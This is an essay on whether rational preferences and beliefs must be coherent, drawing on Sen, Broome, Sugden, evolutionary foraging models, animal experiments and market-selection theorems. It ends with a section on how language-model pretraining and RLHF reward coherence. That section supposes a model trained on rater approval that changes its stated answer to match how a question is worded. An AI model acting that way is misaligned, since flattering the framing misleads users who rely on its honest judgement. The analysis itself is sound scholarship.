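The remaining proposal is objective value, the idea that some things are better for people than others whether or not they want them. A preference could then be mistaken in much the same way as a belief. Defenders of coherence would also regain the argument they lost. Broome thinks the relation "better for a person" obeys the rules of coherence fairly well, though not perfectly. If the relation is transitive, anyone with cyclic preferences must rank at least one pair wrongly, just as anyone with cyclic beliefs about the towns' populations must.

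But a follower of Hume will ask what makes poetry better than darts for someone who prefers darts, and no experiment could answer that. Objective value would be the closest equivalent to accuracy, but it is the standard whose existence is most in doubt.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen argued that relying on coherence alone, without these uncertain outside standards, fails too. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

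His best-known example is a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when the fruit basket reaches her with one apple in it. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. There is nothing wrong with her choices, but they break the rule that adding a third option should not reverse someone's preference between the first two. She prefers taking nothing to taking the apple, and adding a second apple reverses that preference.

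Two actions, unlike two statements, cannot contradict each other on their own. If a guest takes an apple on one occasion but leaves the last one on another, whether she is inconsistent depends on what she is trying to do. She has failed if she wants as much fruit as possible, but she has done well both times if she wants fruit without being rude. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

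In another of his examples, the menu provides information. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea instead of staying at home, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes what they believe about the host, so it would be odd to demand that they ignore it.

Arkes and colleagues use Sen's dinner guest to argue that coherence cannot be a universal test of rationality. To the objectives and values that Sen says matter beyond the choices themselves, they add the environment. But objectives and values still belong to the person. Sen's argument shows that we need to know what the guest wants before we can say whether her choices fit together, not that we should judge her by her health or wealth. Coherence between her choices and her aims could still matter.

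### A consistent rule with inconsistent results

The guest may be following a simple rule, such as taking the last item only when everyone else has had one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer generalise this point in *Behavioral inconsistencies do not imply inconsistent strategies*, using the example of parents who divide their time equally among the children at home. If the parents have one unit of time to give each year, and three children born three years apart who each leave home at 18, the eldest and youngest receive 8.5 units each over their childhoods. The middle child receives only 7, because there is always a sibling at home too. An observer might suspect favouritism, though the parents applied the same fair rule every year.

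Their main example is a rule for choosing between gambles, called the priority heuristic. For gambles that involve only gains, it works as follows:

1. Compare the smallest amounts that each gamble can pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting those minimums. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower chance.
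3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger top prize.

Someone who follows this rule will gamble on a 5% chance of $100 rather than take a sure $5. The minimums are only $5 apart and the chances of getting them differ by only 5 percentage points, so the person chooses the option with the larger prize. The same rule leads them to play safe and take a sure $95 over a 95% chance of $100, because the minimums are $95 apart.

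This is a good reason not to call people fickle when their attitude to risk seems to vary. It is not a defence of incoherence, because the rule's thresholds can produce a cycle, as the restaurant threshold did with the towns. Consider three gambles on a coin toss:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | $104 | $0 |
| B | $102 | $6 |
| C | $100 | $12 |

The minimums of A and B are only $6 apart, so a person following the rule chooses A for its larger prize, and chooses B over C for the same reason. But the minimums of A and C are $12 apart, so the person chooses C over A. A trader who knew the rule could exploit this person, and would find it easier the more reliably the person followed the rule.

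Hertwig and Gigerenzer go further and question whether people have preferences at all. Most people keep the default on organ donation, so most Austrians, who would have to opt out, count as donors, and most Germans, who would have to opt in, do not. This difference does not show that Austrians care more about strangers. If behaviour often comes from rules like keeping the default, some supposed conflicts between preferences may not involve preferences.

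### Redescribing the options

Defenders of coherence can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of several apples are different options. The guest prefers taking one of several apples to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. Those preferences are coherent.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences form a cycle. Maurice explains that staying at home makes him look like a coward if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. He therefore has four options, and ranks them as follows:

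1. Staying at home after turning down Rome
2. Visiting Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Staying at home after turning down mountaineering

Redescribing the options removes the cycle, but anyone can do this. The person who preferred an apple to a banana, a banana to a pear and a pear to an apple could say that an apple chosen over a banana is a different thing from an apple turned down for a pear. If each fruit counts as a different option in each comparison, there are six options, and each appears in only one comparison, so no cycle is possible. Transitivity then rules out nothing, which Broome calls the emptiness problem. The trader's victim would be coherent but would still lose three cents every round.

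Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the plain descriptions and change the rule. They list the choices a norm forbids, such as taking the only apple, and require people to pick the best of the remaining options. The guest meets this requirement, because she prefers an apple to nothing and takes one whenever the norm allows it. But the same problem returns, because they allow almost any list. If the list forbids everything except what the person chose, any behaviour will pass. Bossert and Suzumura say they are not recommending arbitrary norms, but their method does not identify the reasonable ones.

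Broome solves this by limiting which differences between outcomes count. One version treats two outcomes as distinct only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Another lets people draw any distinctions but requires them to be indifferent when a distinction gives no good reason for a preference. Either way, some preferences are irrational in themselves, however well they fit with the rest. Someone who follows Hume but still demands coherence cannot accept that. Broome concludes that this person must "either become extreme or cease to be a Humean", where the extreme position is that any pattern of choices is acceptable.

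The philosopher James Dreier proposed a solution in 1996, which was to ask Maurice whether he cares what he turned down. His preferences are fine if he does, but irrational if he doesn't or if he never noticed the cycle. Mamou objects that Dreier's test relies on imaginary comparisons between options that nobody could face together, but also thinks that Hume's followers can answer Broome's argument. In Mamou's view, decision theory assumes that the options are already described in the way that matters to the person, so it needs a separate theory of which descriptions do that.

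Dreier's approach seems the most promising because it gives researchers something to check. If the guest really cares about manners, she should also leave the last biscuit, and she might take the last apple if everyone else had gone home. If Maurice fears looking like a coward, he should mind less when nobody will find out what he turned down. An excuse invented after the fact is unlikely to pass many such tests. Transitivity would then rule out some behaviour without anyone having to decide what is worth wanting. But a researcher could no longer apply it "syntactically", by looking only at the pattern of choices.

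Another response is to leave the options alone and accept that even transitivity has exceptions. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, criticises attempts to save the rules by redescribing outcomes. Sugden gives a technical reason to be wary of them, which he illustrates with regret. Suppose that someone draws a ball from an urn with equal numbers of red, white and blue balls, and that three tickets pay as follows:

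| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| G | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| H | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Each ticket is worth $20 on average. Cathy hates missing out, and missing out on $20 hurts her more than twice as much as missing out on $10. Choosing F over G means she will miss out on $10 if the ball is red or white, while choosing G over F means she will miss out on $20 if it is blue. She therefore prefers F to G and, for the same reason, G to H and H to F. Her preferences form a cycle, but they follow from a feeling that Hume would have no grounds to call unreasonable.

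Counting "$10 after passing up $30" as a different outcome from "$10 after passing up $20" would remove the cycle, but Leonard Savage's proof that coherent people maximise average utility would no longer apply. That proof, which made transitivity so useful to economists, assumes that any outcome can follow any event, and that a person could face a choice between any two of the resulting options. But nobody can choose between F with G as the rejected alternative and F with H as the rejected alternative, because each exists only as part of a different choice.

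### Why choices should be consistent

Sugden doubts that Hume's argument leaves coherence as the only standard for preferences, because it may leave no standard at all. If a desire cannot be true or false, it is hard to see how two desires could contradict each other. To show that cyclic preferences are irrational, one would have to find a false or inconsistent belief behind them, and no such belief lies behind Cathy's.

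He makes the same point about completeness, the rule that a person must either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. Jane can have £10 for certain, or £15,000 if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row (a 1 in 1,024 chance). She wants the £15,000 very much but is unlikely to get it, and she cannot say which option she prefers. She still cannot say if the sure amount is £10.01. If she were indifferent in both cases, transitivity would make her indifferent between £10 and £10.01, but she obviously prefers £10.01.

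Jane therefore has no settled preference, which is different from being indifferent. If she has to choose, her choice may depend on the wording of the question. Psychologists would call this a framing effect, and many economists would call it irrational. Sugden replies that she has made no error of fact or logic, because her desires do not contain enough information to settle the matter.

Sugden does suggest one reason why consistency might matter. Perhaps a choice is rational if the person can give reasons sufficient to settle it. Choosing would then commit the person to those reasons, and two choices would be inconsistent if no single set of reasons could support both. Someone might therefore want to be coherent as a way of living by principles they have chosen. But Sugden presents this as an ideal that people may not be able to reach, and Jane would not be irrational for falling short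 of it.

Others disagree about whether coherence is a requirement. Gustafsson extends the money-pump argument from transitivity to completeness. Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that the main rules of decision theory cannot be defended as general requirements of taking good means to one's ends. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman defend "inclusive rationality", a looser view that sets no rules for the structure of preferences. Fumagalli criticises this view in *Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality*.

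The money pump is the best answer to Sugden's doubt, because it does not require desires to be true or to contradict each other. Ending up with the same apple and less money is worse by the person's own standard. But the argument defends coherence only as a means to success, so it gives no reason to be coherent to someone who does not mind losing the money, and little reason to someone who will never meet the trader.

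## Whether natural selection produces coherent agents

Natural selection acts only on reproductive success, so it favours coherence and accuracy only where they help animals to survive and breed. An animal that wastes food by going round in circles should leave fewer offspring than one that doesn't, so incoherence may harm it much as it harms someone who loses money to the trader in a money pump. Hammond expected evolution to favour accuracy as well. In a passage that Polonioli quotes, he wrote that natural selection apparently rests on "good, accurate empirical correctness".

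### A forager whose best choices form a cycle

In 2007 the biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer published a model of an animal trying to survive the winter. Arkes and colleagues use it as an example of what they call "adaptive incoherence". The animal can store up to 40 units of energy, burns one unit each period, and starves if its reserves reach zero. In each period it chooses a patch to feed in. There it finds either two units of food or none, and a predator may kill it.

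| Patch | Chance of food | Chance of death from a predator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When the animal's reserves are between 15 and 38 units, it is most likely to survive if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

C is better than B because it has more food and the same danger. The other two choices depend on which patches the animal will have available later, and the model assumes that it will face the same pair from then on. Suppose it has 20 units and must choose between A and B. An animal that fed only in B would have about a 1.8% chance of eventually starving if it started with 20 units, 2.2% with 19, and 1.5% with 21. Feeding in B now instead of A makes it 5 percentage points more likely to go up to 21 rather than down to 19. That cuts its risk of starving by about 37 in 100,000, which far outweighs the 1 in 100,000 risk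 from predators.

If the choice is between A and C, the animal can recover from almost any shortage by feeding in C. If it started with 20 units and fed only there, its chance of starving would be about 1 in 3.5 billion. It gains almost nothing by going to C now, so it does better to rest in A until its reserves fall below about 15 units. (These figures leave out the 40-unit limit and the danger of later trips to C, but including them leads to the same choices.) There is no cycle below 15 units, where the animal prefers either of the other patches to A, or above 38, where it prefers A to both.

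An animal could avoid the cycle by always preferring C to A, but this would be dangerous. When A and C are the options, an animal that follows the best policy has about a 1 in 2.7 million risk of death per period, compared with 1 in 100,000 for an animal that always feeds in C. Over 10,000 periods, about 0.4% of animals following the best policy would die, compared with almost 10% of those that always feed in C.

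### One goal behind the cycle

A defender of coherence can reply that all of these choices serve one goal, survival. The animal is comparing plans, and "A now, with B to fall back on" is a different plan from "A now, with C to fall back on". It ranks every plan by the chance of surviving, and that ranking has no cycles. The forum post *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* makes a similar point about a later model. Preferring A to B when more B is likely to be available later does not imply preferring A to B in all circumstances.

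Arkes and colleagues answer a version of this reply that appeals to the animal's energy reserves. They say that reserves are not part of the definition of transitivity, which is supposed to apply to any subject. This is true, but reserves could not explain the cycle anyway, because an animal with 20 units makes all three choices. The choices differ in the animal's future prospects. If patches came and went at random, those prospects would be the same whichever pair it faced today, so each patch would have a single value for an animal with 20 units, and the cycle would disappear.

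If this reply is right, selection can still produce animals that behave as if they were maximising one quantity. The reply also avoids the emptiness problem that redescribing options can create, because it predicts that the cycle will appear only at certain levels of reserves and only if the animal expects the pair of patches to last. But it also implies, as Sen argued, that choices alone do not show whether an animal is coherent, since an observer also has to know how much energy the animal has and what it can expect to find later.

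In 2014 McNamara, Trimmer and Houston published another model, in which options take different amounts of time. University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* illustrates it with a property developer who renovates and sells one house at a time. Suppose the developer has six months and considers these houses:

| House | Profit | Time needed | Still for sale in three months? |
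|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30,000 | 3 months | No |
| B | £50,000 | 6 months | No |
| C | £55,000 | 3 months | Yes |

If only A and B are for sale, the developer should buy B. If only B and C are for sale, the developer should buy C. But if only A and C are for sale, the developer should buy A first and then C, for a total of £85,000. The first purchases form a cycle, even though the developer always maximises profit. If all three houses are for sale, the developer should again start with A, so adding C reverses the choice between A and B.

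This depends on A selling quickly. If A stayed on the market, the developer could buy A and C in either order. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* notes a similar limit on the 2014 model, which produces such reversals only when options may be unavailable later. Animals looking for food often face this situation.

### Experiments with animals

These models show that a well-adapted animal could make cyclic choices, but it is harder to establish whether real animals do so for these reasons. Unlike people, who can be told what their options are, animals have to learn by trying them, which can leave them hungrier in one part of an experiment than in another.

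Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, tested this with starlings. The birds chose between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal after a shorter one. During training they also had a third option that was worse than both, in one of two versions, one of which supplied more food overall. Birds trained with the leaner version tended to choose the larger meal more often, as if an irrelevant option had changed their preferences. But when the researchers gave the birds extra food to make up the difference, they found no such effect.

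Each group had only six birds, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Stronger evidence comes from a test without the third option, in which the researchers varied only the amount of extra food. Birds that got less extra food had a significantly stronger preference for the larger meal, so hunger alone can produce a shift in preference that looks like incoherence.

Other choices that look irrational may come from rules that work in the wild. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) reports that starlings accepted a lower chance of food to learn sooner whether food was coming. They got less food as a result, because they could do nothing with the information. The same preference would help if the birds could act on what they learned, as a predator can by abandoning a chase once it knows its prey has escaped.

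Kacelnik and his colleagues concluded from such cases that biologists and economists could reconcile their views. They defined biological rationality as "consistent fitness maximization", which makes coherence part of being well adapted. Berg and Gigerenzer rejected this reconciliation. They pointed to Kacelnik's own examples of animals that benefit from breaking the rules of coherence, such as those that sometimes try a poorer food source to check whether it has improved. They also cited his example of female ruffs, a kind of wading bird, that do worse when they obey one of these rules. They asked why biologists should go on measuring departures from coherence if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

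One answer is that departures from coherence can be informative, as when the starlings' apparent incoherence led researchers to discover the effect of hunger. But Berg and Gigerenzer are right that Kacelnik's definition depends mainly on fitness. An animal that maximises fitness will be coherent once its options are fully described, but an animal can also be coherent while maximising something useless.

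Many animals make transitive choices. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* reports that male flies ranked females from 10 inbred strains in a consistent order, and that their choices brought them more offspring. The evidence on nematode worms is mixed. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* reports that the worms' food choices were coherent. But *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* describes worms that preferred one smell to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The researchers had searched for a combination of doses that would produce a cycle, so the result doesn't show how often worms encounter such a combination in the soil.

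Coherence may also depend on how much a choice matters. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* found that monkeys chose more consistently when hungry, and that their choices formed cycles when they were full. A full monkey loses little by taking the wrong piece of fruit. It may also have had no strong preference, and since the monkeys faced each pair only twice, some of the cycles could be due to chance.

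### Whose success selection serves

The argument from fitness to coherence assumes that an organism has one goal. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues that biologists can treat an organism as an agent if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. Eyes, legs and a fear of heights, for example, help an animal to survive and reproduce. But an animal can also have parts that work against one another. Some genes spread by destroying sperm that do not carry them, even though this makes the male less fertile.

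Relatives complicate the goal further. Suppose an animal can give up one offspring so that its sister has three more. Full sisters share half of their genes on average, so the sister's three extra offspring pass on as many of the helper's genes as 1.5 offspring of its own would, and the helper gives up only one. Biologists can predict such behaviour by imagining an agent that values its sister's offspring half as much as its own. This works well when the effects of helping add up, but it becomes more complicated when the benefit depends on whether the sister is helping too.

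Whether selection maximises fitness at all is also controversial. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that the idea has a bad reputation in population genetics but remains widespread elsewhere in biology. Sickle-cell disease shows one difficulty. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene tend to do best. But on average a quarter of the children of two such people inherit two copies and have the disease, and another quarter inherit none and lack the gene's protection against malaria. Selection keeps the gene common but cannot give everyone the best combination.

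Even the ranking of types by fitness may not be transitive. If one strain outgrows a reference strain by 5% and another outgrows the same reference by 3%, the first should outgrow the second by about 2%. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports clear departures from this rule in several combinations of strains, typically around 20% in either direction. How well a strain does depends on which others are present, so there may be no single measure of fitness that selection increases.

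Selection can also favour choices that are bad for the individual making them. *To maximize or randomize?* describes a model by Brennan and Lo in which every member of a generation faces the same risk. Suppose birds live for one year and must nest in a valley or on a hill. In a sunny year, which has a 75% chance, each valley nest produces three chicks and each hill nest produces none. In a wet year, the results are reversed. A bird that nests in the valley averages 2.25 chicks, against 0.75 on the hill. But a lineage that always nests in the valley will die out in the first wet year. The lineage whose members choose the valley at random 75% of the time grows fastest over time, with typical growth of about 71% a year.

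Psychologists call this pattern probability matching, and usually count it as an error when people do it in guessing games. In the model, it helps a lineage only because all the birds share the same weather. If each nest's luck were independent, the lineage that always chose the valley would win.

### Errors with unequal costs

Selection does not guarantee accuracy either. It acts on what animals do as a result of their beliefs, and some errors cost far more than others. Suppose a walker often hears rustling in the grass, and 5% of the rustles are snakes. Jumping back always prevents a bite and costs one unit of energy, while a bite costs 100. Over 100 rustles, the costs are as follows:

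| Policy | False alarms | Bites | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never jump | 0 | 5 | 500 |
| Always jump | 95 | 0 | 100 |

The walker who always jumps does so needlessly 95 times but loses a fifth as much overall. Jumping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a snake is above 1%. Psychologists call this idea error management. When evidence is unreliable and one kind of error is much more harmful than the other, selection favours making many minor errors to avoid the serious one.

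*Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* applies the idea to people who are generous to strangers they will never meet again. If a person gives up 1 unit of benefit by being generous to a stranger and 10 by losing a long-term partner, they should be generous unless they are more than 91% sure that they will not meet the stranger again. In a simulation based on this logic, generosity in one-off encounters evolved even though nobody could learn anyone else's reputation.

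But a cautious action does not require an inaccurate belief. One walker may know that only 5% of rustles are snakes and jump because a bite would be so bad. Another may jump because he thinks the chance is 60%. The first has an average Brier score of 0.0475 and the second 0.35, yet they jump equally often, with the same consequences. Both are coherent if they give the remaining probability to "not a snake". If rustles were all that mattered, selection would not favor either walker.

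Selection could favour the biased belief if an animal cannot adjust its actions to the harm each mistake would do. For example, if its brain made it jump only when a snake seemed more likely than not, it would have to overestimate the danger to jump at a 5% risk. But a biased belief can do harm in other decisions. Suppose the walker is carrying a heavy load and can't jump, but a path with one rustling patch of grass would save him 10 units of energy. With a 5% chance of a bite, the expected loss is 5 units, so he should take the path. If he thinks the chance is 60%, he will expect to lose 60 units and avoid it. An animal that uses the same belief for many decisions therefore has more to gain from accuracy.

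### Beliefs that help by being false

Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett's *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009) looked for clearer cases in which evolution might have favoured a belief because its falsehood was useful. They set aside false beliefs that result from a breakdown, such as delusions, and those that are side effects of a system that usually works well. They thought many of the usual examples of error management could be cautious actions rather than false beliefs. Their best candidates were positive illusions, in which people overrate their own abilities and prospects.

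A patient who overestimates the chance of recovery might cope better with a difficult treatment. But it is hard to show that the overestimate causes the better coping, because patients who are healthier to begin with also have more reason to be optimistic.

Polonioli, citing McKay and Dennett, calls the case for adaptive inaccuracy convincing. It is convincing against Hammond's assumption that fitness and accuracy always go together. But McKay and Dennett list few likely examples, and most of the beliefs an animal needs, such as where to find food, are useful only if they are roughly true.

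### Whether markets reward accurate beliefs

Economists have asked a similar question about markets, with wealth in place of offspring. Suppose two traders with $100 each bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One knows this, while the other thinks the coin is fair. Each divides all their money between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign, and the winning bets share the pot in proportion to their size. If the first toss is heads, the accurate trader has $60 on it and the other has $50, so the accurate trader ends up with about $109 and the other with about $91. If it is tails, the accurate trader ends up with about $89 and the other with about $111.

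Heads multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average growth in the logarithm of the ratio is

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per toss.

After 100 tosses, the accurate trader will typically have about 88% of the money. This growth rate equals the difference between the two traders' expected logarithmic scores, so in this market wealth moves to the trader who is more accurate by a proper scoring rule.

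Small errors survive much longer. The trader who believes in a 50% chance of heads falls to 1% of the wealth after about 230 tosses. A trader who believes in a 58% chance would take about 5,600.

Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 2006, proved much more general versions of this result. Their traders choose how much to save as well as what to bet on, and they can have different attitudes to risk. Traders with less accurate beliefs eventually lose almost all of their share of the wealth, provided that all the traders are equally patient, can bet on every event that matters, plan sensibly and avoid any risk of ruin. The total wealth in the economy must also stay within limits. An accurate trader who bet everything on heads would lose it all at the first tails, like the birds that always nested in the valley.

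If one trader is more patient, accuracy may not be enough. In the general model, a trader's long-run survival depends on

ln(patience) − inaccuracy,

where patience is the value the trader puts on consumption in the next period relative to the same consumption now. Inaccuracy is the expected shortfall in logarithmic score compared with someone who knows the true chances. Suppose the accurate trader has a patience of 0.95, and the trader who thinks the coin is fair has 0.98. Their totals are −0.051 and −0.040, so the inaccurate trader eventually takes over because he saves more.

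Accurate traders can also lose when nobody can bet on certain important events. Blume and Easley show that a trader who is wrongly optimistic about an investment may therefore save more and end up with most of the wealth. If traders could bet on every event, accurate traders could profit from this mistake until the optimist was poor.

These theorems assume that every trader starts out with coherent beliefs, so they explain how markets select for accuracy among coherent traders, but not how traders become coherent. Incoherent traders can also lose money directly to arbitrage, as people who reversed their preferences did in the arbitrage experiments. But someone has to notice the incoherence and be able to trade on it, and a foraging animal rarely faces anyone like that.

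## Which standard AI training selects on

The developers of an AI system choose what to reward, whereas natural selection and markets reward whatever happens to help an animal or a trader. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contains billions of adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers so that the model's output gets a better score. Developers usually start by scoring how well the model predicts text. They then score how much people like its answers and whether its answers pass an automatic check. None of these scores tests coherence, so training penalises incoherence only where it lowers the score.

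### Predicting text

In the first stage, called pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its penalty, called log loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.61 if it was 1%.

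Log loss is a proper scoring rule. If q is the share of writers who continue with a particular token and p is the model's probability for it, the expected penalty, added up over all tokens, is

−Σ q ln p = −Σ q ln q + Σ q ln(q/p).

Only the last term depends on the model. It is zero if p equals q for every token and positive otherwise, so the model does best by matching how often people write each continuation.

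Training a model to predict the next word rewards accuracy about text, which can differ from accuracy about the things the text describes. Suppose 80% of writers who begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney". A model that gives these words probabilities of 80% and 20% has an expected penalty (log loss) of 0.50. A model that gives them 99% and 1% has a higher expected penalty, 0.93, even though Canberra is the capital.

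A perfect predictor of human text would therefore reproduce human incoherence. Suppose people usually put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, but put the chance of a dry day at 40% when asked about that instead. The model scores best by predicting both answers, and lowering the 40% to 30% so that the two sum to 100% would make its predictions worse. Similarly, if the text included records of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, the model should predict that many people will reverse their preferences.

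The model's own probabilities are coherent throughout. The probabilities for the next token always sum to 1, and multiplying them along a string gives the probability of the whole string:

P(string) = P(first token) × P(second | first) × P(third | first two) × …

But these are probabilities of strings, not of rain. Suppose a model asked "Is Alton larger than Barton?" gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, and when asked "Is Barton larger than Alton?" gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%. It will usually contradict itself, but its probabilities break no axiom, because answers to two different questions are two different events. Similarly, a psychologist can coherently be certain that a participant will give an incoherent answer to the Linda problem.

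Text prediction still pushes a model somewhat towards coherent answers. A writer who gives two related probabilities in one paragraph has usually made them consistent, so a model that predicts text well should do the same. And where most writers know the facts, copying those writers makes the model accurate and therefore nearly coherent. Pretraining should leave a model more coherent within a passage than across separate conversations, much as the students in Collins and colleagues' data found it easier to be coherent when related questions were asked together.

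### Training on human preferences

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question helpfully. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then on people's opinions of its own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* gives the usual formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

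P(people prefer the first) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

A lead of 1 point means that 73% of people should prefer the first answer, and a lead of 2 points means 88%.

Because the scores are numbers, the ranking they produce is always transitive, which makes the reward model coherent even when the raters' preferences aren't. Suppose that two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The formula fits these preferences best by giving all three the same score, which predicts an even split for each pair and loses the cycle. RLHF Book lists other ways real preferences don't fit the formula: they drift over time, depend on how someone frames the question, and have several dimensions that the formula reduces to one number.

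That coherence does not carry over to what the language model says, because the scores only compare answers to the same prompt. One rater may approve of a 70% forecast of rain while another, in a separate conversation, approves of a 40% forecast that the same day will be dry, and neither sees that the two add up to more than 100%. If both figures appeared in one answer, a careful rater would probably mark it down. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that RLHF and a related method, direct preference optimisation, extract a training signal from feedback but do not enforce coherence on the model's output.

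This stage rewards winning raters' approval, so accuracy helps only as far as raters can recognise it. If raters like answers that agree with the way they worded the question, a model wins the most approval by changing its answer to match the wording. A model that did this would resemble the foraging animal whose choices formed a cycle, because it would be consistently pursuing one goal even though its stated opinions contradicted one another.

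### Checkable tasks and resolved forecasts

Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers and writing programs that have to pass a set of tests. The reward is often 1 for passing and 0 for failing, which measures accuracy in mathematics and success in programming.

Here incoherence lowers the model's reward if it leads to a failure. A solution that treats a number as even in one line and odd in the next will usually come out wrong. A programming agent with cyclic preferences among three ways of organising its files might keep switching between them until it runs out of steps. But if it has 100 steps, needs 70 for the task, and uses 10 each time it goes round the cycle, it can go round three times and still get full reward. A fourth time would leave it too few steps to finish. If developers also penalise each step, every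 cycle lowers the reward.

A reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalize incoherence that leaves that answer unchanged. A model that solves the problem still gets a reward of 1 if it adds that it is 90% sure the answer is right and 90% sure it is wrong, or if its working contradicts itself but reaches the right number.

Training on forecasts comes closer to rewarding coherence, because it can score the probabilities themselves. The model gives a probability for an event, and once the outcome is known, developers score it with the Brier score or another proper scoring rule. This pulls each answer towards the best probability the model can give with its information. If its answers about A and not-A both reach that point, they will sum to 1, even if the two questions never appeared together. There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Andrews reports that in 2025 Chandak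 and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions, which reduced the opportunities for arbitrage between its answers to related questions, though the training did not target consistency.

The incentive to become coherent is weak when the incoherence is small. For someone who gives A a probability of 0.7 and not-A 0.5, the guaranteed gain from becoming coherent is 0.02, while the score varies by 0.40 depending on whether A happens. A developer therefore needs many forecasts to distinguish the benefit of coherence from luck. If training includes only questions about whether something will happen, and none about whether it will fail to happen, the training score doesn't cover answers to the second kind of question.

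Andrews proposes penalising incoherence directly, which doesn't require data on outcomes. For probabilities, the penalty is the largest sure profit per dollar staked that a bettor could make from the model's answers. For answers of 0.7 and 0.5, it is 10 cents. For choices between goods, he would use the budget-shrinking score that Choi and colleagues used to compare Dutch households. Developers could generate as many test questions as they liked and reword them, and a model that changed its answer with the wording would be penalised. Andrews would check consistency only within a role, such as weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether a model's answers in different roles ought to agree.

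A model could avoid the penalty on pairs of opposite claims by giving every claim a probability of 50%, so the penalty cannot replace a test of accuracy. Andrews recommends using it alongside other training signals, and notes that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible beliefs and goals.

### The argument that capable AI will be coherent

Some researchers expect AI systems to become coherent even if nobody trains them to be. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless their makers counteract them. One is the tendency of self-improving systems to clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In a talk that Self-Aware Systems published as *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines a chess program that must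 also play checkers. Before each action it has to decide which game to play, so it needs some way to weigh one against the other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He starts with a money pump, but his example of a hospital administrator is more useful because it needs no trader. Suppose the administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. He spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. If he had bought the machine instead, he would have saved two more people and had $900,000 left. Unless his decisions fit some consistent price for a life, he could usually save more people with the same budget. (Large purchases that he can't afford complicate this slightly.)

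Yudkowsky calls a plan "dominated" if some other plan does strictly better. He concedes that perfect coherence takes too much computation in complicated problems, but says a powerful AI will still look coherent to people if its remaining mistakes are too subtle for them to notice. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* applies this idea to selection, claiming that a strong and general enough selection process should remove any incoherence that humans could easily predict.

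The argument combines three claims that each need different support: optimal agents are coherent, training produces agents that are nearly optimal where developers test them, and these agents stay coherent elsewhere.

### Optimal agents

The statistician Abraham Wald gave the claim about optimal agents a formal version in the 1940s, now called the complete class theorem. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient after a test that comes out positive for 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. Leaving an ill patient untreated costs 10, and treating a healthy one costs 1. The doctor could follow any of four simple rules:

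| Rule | Average cost if the patient is ill | Average cost if the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 0 | 1 |
| Treat if the test is positive | 2 | 0.1 |
| Treat if the test is negative | 8 | 0.9 |
| Never treat | 10 | 0 |

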